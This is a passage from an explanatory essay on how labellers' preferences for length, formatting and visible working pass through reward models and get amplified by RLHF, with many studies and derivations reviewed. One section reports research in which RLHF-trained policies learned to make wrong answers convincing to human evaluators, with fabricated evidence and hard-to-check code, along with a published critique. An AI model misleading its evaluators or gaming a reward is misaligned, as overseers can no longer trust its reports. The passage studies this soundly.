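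A labeller who likes to see working, confirms the final number and misses the false line will prefer C to A. That label trains the reward model to score a right answer with a false step above the right answer alone. A labeller who checks nothing will even prefer D, which has the wrong result, to A. Labelling each step would catch the error in C, but when labellers compare whole answers, the error affects the label only if they notice it.

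This makes a count of wins for answers with steps hard to interpret. The count could be high because labellers understand the working and value it, or because they are impressed that it is there. The difference matters most for problems harder than Joe's, where checking a line takes effort.

### What developers tell labellers, and the reasons labellers give

Labellers also follow instructions, so their choices don't only reflect their own preferences. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations include clear language and "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as examples of helpfulness. They also discourage repeating information from the question, so a strict labeller could mark B down for opening with the five rounds of three minutes.

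Under the same instructions, labellers should avoid false or misleading answers, and for most tasks put this ahead of helpfulness. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The instructions neither require nor forbid showing steps. Someone checking a child's homework might want B, while someone who just needs the number might want A. OpenAI used somewhat different priorities when it collected the training comparisons, with helpfulness first, so the published instructions are only a partial guide to the labels that trained InstructGPT.

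Other instructions explicitly favour steps. *Step Guided Reasoning* (2024), a paper on a prompting method for mathematics, reports a test in which ten experienced mathematics annotators compared answers to 20 problems. The rubric covered correctness, clarity of reasoning, logical rigour and completeness of the steps, and annotators were more likely to favour answers with clear, well-explained steps. Any preference for steps in such labels partly reflects the rubric. That may be what a developer wants from a mathematics tutor, but it isn't evidence of what people would choose without such a rubric.

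In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset Nvidia published in 2024 with labellers' written reasons for their choices, only 5.9% of the justifications mention style. This figure may understate how much format influences labellers. A labeller who finds an answer "clearer" or "more complete" may be responding to its layout without saying so, and people are often poor at describing why they chose something.

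Some Community Alignment labellers explained their choices, so Movva and colleagues could compare the stated reasons with patterns in the answers. For each of 5,000 pairs, an AI judge checked whether the explanation matched any of the four main differences that the researchers' method had found between the answers. The judge found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features. The explanations therefore contain information about how the answers differ. Labellers seldom mention style, but their explanations are too incomplete to conclude from this that style seldom affects them.

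### Longer and more structured answers tend to win

The largest studies of what labellers choose are about length and layout. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected in mid-2024. They summarise each trait in a number called strength:

$$\text{strength} = (2w - 1) \times \text{relevance}.$$

Here $w$ is how often labellers chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait applied. A strength of 0 means that the trait tells us nothing about the votes. The win rates below follow from the published figures and are approximate:

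| The answer... | Relevance | Win rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | +0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | +0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | +0.11 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |

Structure and length have the highest strengths, but mostly because so many pairs differ in them. When answers differed in correctness, labellers chose the more correct one more reliably than they chose the longer or better-structured one when answers differed in length or structure.

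Even that is uncertain, because Gemini also judged correctness. Findeis and colleagues compared its judgements with those of two of the researchers on 101 pairs. When both Gemini and the researchers thought a trait applied, they agreed 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose and 89% of the time on which was more structured, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. Gemini also tended to mark the same answers as correct, long and well structured. This could be a real pattern in the answers or a bias in Gemini. Either way, as in the 65% example, labellers may prefer long answers partly because those answers are correct.

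In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers. All of them favoured verbosity and structured formatting, experts least and GPT-4 Turbo most. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely more on simple rules of thumb. Experts may also notice more errors in long answers. The differences are modest, though, and hiring experts would not remove the preference for length.

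Longer answers usually contain more headings and lists, so it helps to hold length fixed. Movva and colleagues did this for several datasets. They trained a small neural network to describe the difference between any two answers using a few of 32 features, and had a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when both answers had the same number of words. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised the win rate by 19 points. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

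French data give a more cautious picture. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of some feature than its rival, after allowing for which models wrote the two answers. The estimates shrink as they account for more of the features that occur together:

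| Feature | On its own | With other formatting held fixed | With length and language also held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The last figure for lists is small enough to be chance. Even the 11% increase in odds for bold text would raise an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 52.6%. When Zilinskas and colleagues included all the features together, length added 8.3% to the odds and a more varied vocabulary added 16.8%. They warn that longer answers may be more complete, so holding length fixed may remove some real quality along with the bias.

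Of these features, lists look most like a set of steps, and they have the weakest link to the votes. This is consistent with the LMArena result, which treats headings, lists and bold text as one feature, but it means the large effect of Markdown can't be taken as an effect of numbered steps.

Layout is a poor proxy for reasoning. Rewriting answer B as a numbered list would not change its reasoning, and a list of five things to do in Paris is structured but contains no reasoning. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. This was reasonable, since correctness may dominate the votes on those questions and their method could hardly detect it, but showing the steps matters most on those questions.

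### Evidence about the reasoning itself

There is some evidence that labellers like to see reasoning. When Gemini judged that one answer gave its conclusion with less reasoning than the other, labellers chose the answer with fuller reasoning about 64% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 73% on PRISM and 76% on MultiPref. This effect was larger than that of verbosity. But Gemini found this difference in only 2% of the Arena sample, or about 200 pairs, and Claude doesn't seem to judge by the same standard. The comparisons also didn't control for correctness, so labellers may have preferred the fuller answers because they were right more often.

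In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of question that Movva and colleagues left out. They selected 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and had AI models score the answers on 12 attributes, including completeness, which is whether the explanation covers all the necessary steps or evidence. They then trained a model to predict people's votes from these scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions. They did the same for 80 questions from a smaller benchmark, MT-Bench.

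Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors overall. Three of the researchers also scored a random sample of answers themselves. With their scores, completeness was the best predictor on the Chatbot Arena questions, ahead of plausibility, arithmetic accuracy and correctness. So on questions that call for reasoning, people seem to vote for answers that explain every step.

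There are two reasons for caution. First, complete explanations are probably correct more often, and a prediction model can't fully separate the effect of completeness from that of correctness. Second, Li and colleagues chose questions whose answers were step-by-step or close to it, so the votes mostly compare more complete working with less complete working and provide little evidence on whether people prefer some working to none.

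The result for plausibility is less reassuring. Li and colleagues define plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is true. If plausibility sways voters separately from correctness, an answer like C can do well because the calculation around its false first line looks familiar. Conciseness raised an explanation's predicted chance of winning with some AI scorers and lowered it with others.

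Zhao and colleagues did hold correctness fixed, though for a narrower question and without human labellers. They took 50 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from a benchmark called LiveBench. For each one, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers and kept two that were correct. One of these backtracked, meaning that the model stopped to recheck or redo a step ("Wait", "Let me check"), and the other did not. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, then played the labeller. It received either instructions adapted from InstructGPT's or a short request to pick the better solution. The table gives how often it chose the answer without backtracking:

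| Instructions | Answers compared | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from InstructGPT | Shortest without, longest with | 78% | 52% |
| | Shortest without, shortest with | 72% | 56% |
| Short request | Shortest without, longest with | 94% | 70% |
| | Shortest without, shortest with | 78% | 70% |

The judge usually preferred the answer that went straight to the result. The preference remained when the researchers compared the shortest answer of each kind, so length was probably not the only cause. With InstructGPT's instructions on LiveBench, however, the first comparison came out at 52% to 41%, with the rest undecided. With about 50 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

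The short request also told the judge that both solutions were correct, which may explain some of the gap in results between the two sets of instructions. A reader who knows that an answer is right has less use for the model's rechecking, which might otherwise reassure them or suggest that the model is unsure.

Both answers in these pairs may show steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge would prefer B to A. It does suggest that any preference for visible working is for tidy working. A model may need to try things, notice mistakes and start again to get hard problems right, and comparisons could penalise that part of its reasoning. We don't know whether people share Gemini's preference. The MultiPref results give some reason to expect that they do, perhaps more weakly, but those results cover different traits.

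People don't always want more explanation. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) includes a user study on explanations of how a computer had scheduled some meetings. One group compared explanations of length two and three, and another compared lengths two and four. Most participants in both groups preferred the shorter explanation, and the preference was much stronger when the difference in length was larger. Explaining a schedule is a different task from solving a problem, but the result contrasts with the preference for longer answers in the chat datasets, so the preferred length evidently depends on the task.

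None of these studies had people choose between a bare correct result and the same result with correct working. In a simple experiment, researchers could show labellers A and B for many questions, at several levels of difficulty, and record how often they prefer B. Adding a version of A padded to B's length with a polite sentence or two would separate a preference for steps from a preference for length. Comparing A with C would show how often labellers reward working they haven't checked.

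### When labels don't reflect a stable preference

All of this assumes that labellers have preferences for the labels to record, and many may not. A person who must choose between two similar answers will click on one, and might click on the other an hour later. Labellers may never have thought about whether they want an arithmetic answer to show its steps until they are asked.

The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers limits how often they could have been choosing at random. If they always agreed when they had a real preference and otherwise each tossed a coin, agreeing on half of those pairs, they would be tossing coins on about 55% of all pairs. If they sometimes disagreed for real reasons, that share would be lower.

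Yet low agreement doesn't prove that labellers lack stable values. In the 65% example, all labellers share a firm and sensible value, which is to choose the right result. But the two answers tie on half of the comparisons, so two labellers who pick at random on ties would agree only 75% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's figure. To tell an indifferent labeller from an inconsistent one, researchers would have to show the same person the same pair twice, ideally with the order reversed.

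Labellers can also disagree because their tastes consistently differ. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues had enough labels from many individuals to estimate each person's tastes. Opinions varied most on whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most labellers preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would favour lists, so the minority would get them too. The same could happen with steps if people differ in whether they want them, as a teacher and an accountant might.

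If unstable labels are purely random, they weaken a preference but don't reverse it. Suppose labellers with a real opinion choose the answer with steps 80% of the time, and 40% of all labels are coin tosses. Answers with steps then win 68% of comparisons, and their lead in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 points to about 0.75.

A more serious problem would arise if undecided labellers didn't choose at random. They may pick whatever is easiest to see, such as bold text, a longer answer or a neat column of calculations. The labels would then consistently favour steps, even though few labellers would say on reflection that they wanted them. The French data hint slightly at this. The link between bold text and votes was much weaker when people voted after several turns of conversation than after one. However, Zilinskas and colleagues point out that users choose whether to continue, so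 the two groups may differ in other ways.

The four-premise argument doesn't depend on why the labels lean towards steps, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, including one that no labeller cared about. But the reason matters a great deal to a developer who wants to defend the result by saying that people prefer it.

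## How reinforcement learning enlarges a small preference for a format

The last two premises of the argument are that the reward model learns to score answers with steps higher, and that reinforcement learning then makes the policy write them more often. Together, these two stages can greatly amplify a modest preference. If labellers choose answers with steps 65% of the time, the trained policy could in theory show steps almost always, depending on the strength of the KL penalty.

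### The best policy under a KL penalty

Leave out the term in InstructGPT's objective that mixes in pretraining text. For a single prompt, training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

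where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

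Now suppose that the reward depends only on format, and that answers with steps score $\Delta$ points more than direct answers. If the starting model shows steps in a share $s_0$ of its answers, the best policy shows them in a share $s$, where

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0} \cdot e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

A 65% win rate implies a gap of 0.62 points. If the starting model shows steps 30% of the time, its odds of showing them are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies those odds by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.5, so the model shows steps 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the starting odds by $e^{6.2}$, or about 490, and the model shows steps 99.5% of the time.

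There is a simpler way to see why the effect is so large. In the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{\Delta}$ is just the labellers' odds of choosing steps, here 65/35 or 1.86. The penalty raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is the tenth power when $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the final share for three different preferences, always starting from 30%:

| $\beta$ | Steps win 65% of comparisons | Steps win 52.6% | Steps win 30% |
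|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 55% | 0.009% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's setting) | Over 99.99% | 99% | Practically 0 |

The middle column uses bold text's small advantage in the French arena data. The last column uses the example of the ten questions, in which labellers slightly preferred the direct answer on seven. In that example, optimizing the reward strongly enough would almost eliminate the other format, which was right on all ten.

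Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability that the starting model gives a format, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is whether the format is sampled during training. InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. A format that appears once in a thousand answers would turn up about 256 times, often enough for training to strengthen it. If it appeared only once in a million, the reward model would probably never get an example to score.

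The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$ (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce very different policies with the same $\beta$.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training often stops before it reaches this optimum, because PPO takes a limited number of small steps and developers may end the run early. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit rewarded on arithmetic can spread to other requests. Finally, the formula assumes a fixed bonus for a format, but a real reward model's scores vary with the request. It may score lists higher in travel advice and lower in a letter of condolence.

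Some developers train in rounds and measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. This common practice has the opposite effect, because each round multiplies the odds again. With $\beta = 0.5$, one round raises the 30% share to 60%, and three rounds would raise it to about 95%.

The formula is most useful for showing the direction of the pressure and how quickly it can grow. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real model moves.

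### Pairs that differ only in format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran a controlled test of both premises. They collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from several open models, picked out the answers with a particular feature, such as bold text, and removed that feature while keeping everything else the same. This gave them 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that didn't care about format would choose the formatted version about half the time. These are the actual rates (%) for seven systems that rate or compare answers, counting a tie as half a win:

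| System | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
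| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

Six of the seven systems favoured bold text, most of them overwhelmingly. Most also favoured lists, though the figure for Zephyr-Beta is uncertain because the paper gives 50% in one place and 82% in its appendix. The systems agreed less about emojis and exclamation marks, so they don't simply reward any kind of decoration.

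In one example, GPT-4 compared two worked solutions to a trigonometry problem. Both reached the right answer, and GPT-4 preferred the second, which used more careful notation. After Zhang and colleagues put some of the first solution's text in bold, GPT-4 preferred the first.

Some of the preference for lists may be sensible, since a list run together into a paragraph can be harder to read. Because both versions of a pair contain the same reasoning, the test doesn't measure whether a system would prefer answer B to the bare "375".

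### A few hundred comparisons can be enough

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained bold text or lists. To this they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained a reward model on the result:

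| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

Each column comes from separate reward models, trained with pairs for that format only. With 200 test pairs, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not the jumps to 88% and 77.5%. Pairs making up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred at most, were enough to produce these jumps.

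The few added pairs may have had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by learning to score the format. Nothing in the rest of the data counteracts this, because the researchers had removed the format from it.

Zhang and colleagues' result matters for the first premise of the argument because it suggests that a reward model could learn a preference for reasoning even from the 2% of Chatbot Arena pairs that Gemini classified as differing in reasoning. Real pairs are less clear-cut, though, because they differ in many other ways too, and labellers didn't always choose the answer with fuller reasoning.

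### From the reward model to the policy

To test the last premise, Zhang and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that favoured both bold text and lists. They used PPO and another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the formula for the best policy in reverse. If the best policy for a reward satisfies $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$, then a policy's own probabilities can stand in for a reward. DPO puts them into the Bradley-Terry loss:

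$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} \right).$$

The term with $Z$ cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons. In this experiment, the reward model supplied the comparisons by scoring the policy's own answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers at once. In the iterative version, training ran in three rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new answers and served as the reference for the penalty.

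The starting model was a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that contained bold text or lists, and the other two give accuracy in mathematics:

| Model | Bold | Lists | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
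| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% |

Bold text was rare before reinforcement learning and appeared regularly after it. PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 79 and the odds of a list by about 2.4. The methods that kept generating new answers during training changed the format most, probably because they could keep finding and repeating whatever scored well. Accuracy in mathematics changed much less, and with PPO it fell slightly on GSM8K, so a model can evidently learn to format its answers differently without reasoning much better.

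These policies also did much better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness in which GPT-4 compares answers. With iterative DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that may be real improvement, but GPT-4 favours bold text and lists, and the adjustment covers only length.

The changes are smaller than the formula allows. Zhang and colleagues started PPO with $\beta = 0.01$. At that setting, a bonus of 0.1 points for lists would multiply their odds by about 22,000 and put a list in practically every answer, but the trained policy used lists in fewer than half. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, and the reward model may have favoured lists only on some prompts.

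We also can't attribute the whole change to the added pairs. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues applied offline DPO to a Llama 3 model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. Both became more common even when the reward model's training comparisons included neither format. That reward model started from a language model with its own tendencies, and formats can also spread because they accompany other features that score well.

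### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier warned about length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with automatically generated labels (RLCD). To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. The rest of the gain in reward came from shifting to longer answers.

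| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The Stack figure may look better partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length and could not get much longer.

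The first two rows show that the enlargement starts before reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A weak but simple pattern can dominate the score when the real reasons for a choice are hard to learn.

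They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. The resulting policies beat the fine-tuned model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. AI models judged the comparisons and may also be biased toward longer answers. But that bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length seems to have changed the content of the policies' answers as well as their length.

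A reward for length could also produce step-by-step answers, even if nobody preferred the steps, because a model trained to write a longer answer to the problem about Joe's punches has little to add except the working. None of these three experiments tested this on arithmetic.

### What newer reward models respond to

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since tried to remove the most obvious biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each GSM8K question, they generated a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (both averaged under 200 words) and a version of the right answer padded to about 480 words. They checked how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

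An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, usually chose the right answer when it was the padded one, but otherwise did no better than chance. Several newer models picked the right answer less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Reinforcement learning can enlarge a bias against length just as easily, which would make answers shorter.

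Newer reward models penalise text beyond what a concise right answer contains, but this doesn't mean that they penalise steps. Even the concise right answers averaged 171 words, which is long enough to show working.

All five models also preferred answers without expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer, the models preferred the same answer without the phrase. When the phrase came before the right answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This bias could affect visible reasoning, because a model working through a hard problem often has reason to express doubt.

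Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models check the reasoning they score, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Removing the problem from the input hardly changed the scores, but altering numbers in the solution, disrupting the order of its reasoning or cutting steps off changed them significantly. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent.

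On that view, a reward model might well detect the false line in answer C, "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes". It would be less likely to detect a mistake that comes from misreading the question, such as "4 rounds of 3 minutes is 12 minutes. 12 times 25 is 300." The arithmetic in that answer is correct, and the mistake is visible only when the answer is compared with the question. However, a score that barely changes when the question is removed could still drop when the question is present and contradicts the answer. The test by Xu and colleagues suggests a weakness but doesn't show how often it leads to wrong rankings.

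### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

If a reward model responds to how reasoning looks, reinforcement learning might teach a policy to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a set of coding challenges.

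For QuALITY, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had tended to rely on a few simple tests. The table gives results before and after reinforcement learning:

| | QuALITY, specific reward model | QuALITY, Arena reward model | Programming |
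|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the QuALITY policies produced more consistent arguments for wrong choices and more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

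The QuALITY part of this evidence is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) and found that it cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. A policy can't learn to answer correctly without the necessary information, and a reward model can't check the answer without the passage, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

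Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. They then reran the experiment with the Arena reward model, giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the new model or the new prompts must have removed the decline.

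A longer version of the critique, posted on a forum, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They also argue that many companies cut off long inputs because they can't afford to train on them, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive anyone. They stand by their claim but accept that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

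The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it doesn't support the claim that a standard set-up produces this result. A developer who trains a model to answer questions about a passage would normally let it read the passage. Still, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the experiments with the specific reward model, or the programming experiments. The code cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect in programming. They also accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

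The programming result is therefore the better evidence, and its reward checked too little. The corrected QuALITY run suggests that when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can identify it, training can favour correct answers over ones that only sound correct.

### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedies act on length. Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the KL penalty, which shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges then preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers only 45% of the time. The same change didn't shorten answers on RLCD. Subtracting points from the reward for length stopped training from working in two of the three settings.

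Balancing the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, answers were shorter than before PPO and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model was barely better than chance after balancing. On RLCD, the reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

For bold text and lists, Zhang and colleagues compared two approaches. One was to delete every pair that contained either format, which removed 57% of the data. The other was a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for format. The sum of the two had to predict the comparisons, while an extra term in the loss pushed the quality head's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero. Only the quality head would then serve as the reward. The last two columns give accuracy (%) on parts of RewardBench, an earlier version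 of the test that Fein and colleagues used:

| Reward model | Bold version wins | List version wins | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89.0 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 64.4 | 81.4 |
| Two heads | 50.5 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 89.7 |

Both methods removed the bias, but deleting pairs made the reward model worse at judging answers. The two-headed model was barely worse, once the researchers fixed a problem with rare formats. Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, so they skipped the extra term for those batches. They used the new reward model to rerank existing chatbots, but didn't report training a policy against it.

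Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model after it has been trained. They average its internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing that direction from the activations reduced the length bias without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same method worked for the bias involving expressions of doubt, but not for the tendency to reward flattery or the style of particular language models.

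A reward model can pass all these tests and still train a bad policy. Lamparth and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Fein's, trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted points for each token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. The same training without the penalty did not change accuracy or stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where training can no longer gain reward from one feature and so reinforces another feature correlated with it. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging here, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

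Zhang and colleagues had already found something similar with OffsetBias, which its developers made by training FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases. OffsetBias had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX (77.5%, down from 95.5%) but a stronger preference for lists (84%, up from 68.5%).

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful remedy from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the best policy depends on the starting model's probabilities as well as the rewards, so the same corrected reward model can improve one policy and damage another. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. Twelve showed improvement in a trained policy or in answers selected by the reward model, but their evaluations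 did not measure all the features that might have changed in exchange.

They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two starting models and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. A developer who removed a bonus for visible steps would also have to check at least whether the policy had stopped working problems out, because steps correlate with length, with lists and, on arithmetic, with right answers.

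## Labels on each step of an answer

Someone who compares whole answers can reward working without having checked it. With process feedback, also called process supervision, a labeller or a program judges each step separately. For an answer to question $x$ with steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

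where $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, given the steps before it. An outcome reward ignores the steps and is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one.

A preference for visible working rewards steps for being there, whereas process feedback rewards a step only if it is right. For the four answers to Joe's question, the labels would be:

| Answer | First step | Second step | Number of right steps | Every step right? | Result |
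|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 0 | Yes, trivially | Right |
| B | Right | Right | 2 | Yes | Right |
| C | Wrong | Right | 1 | No | Right |
| D | Right | Wrong | 1 | No | Wrong |

A program that checks the result gives answer C full marks, but labeling each step shows that its first step, "5 plus 3 is 15", is false.

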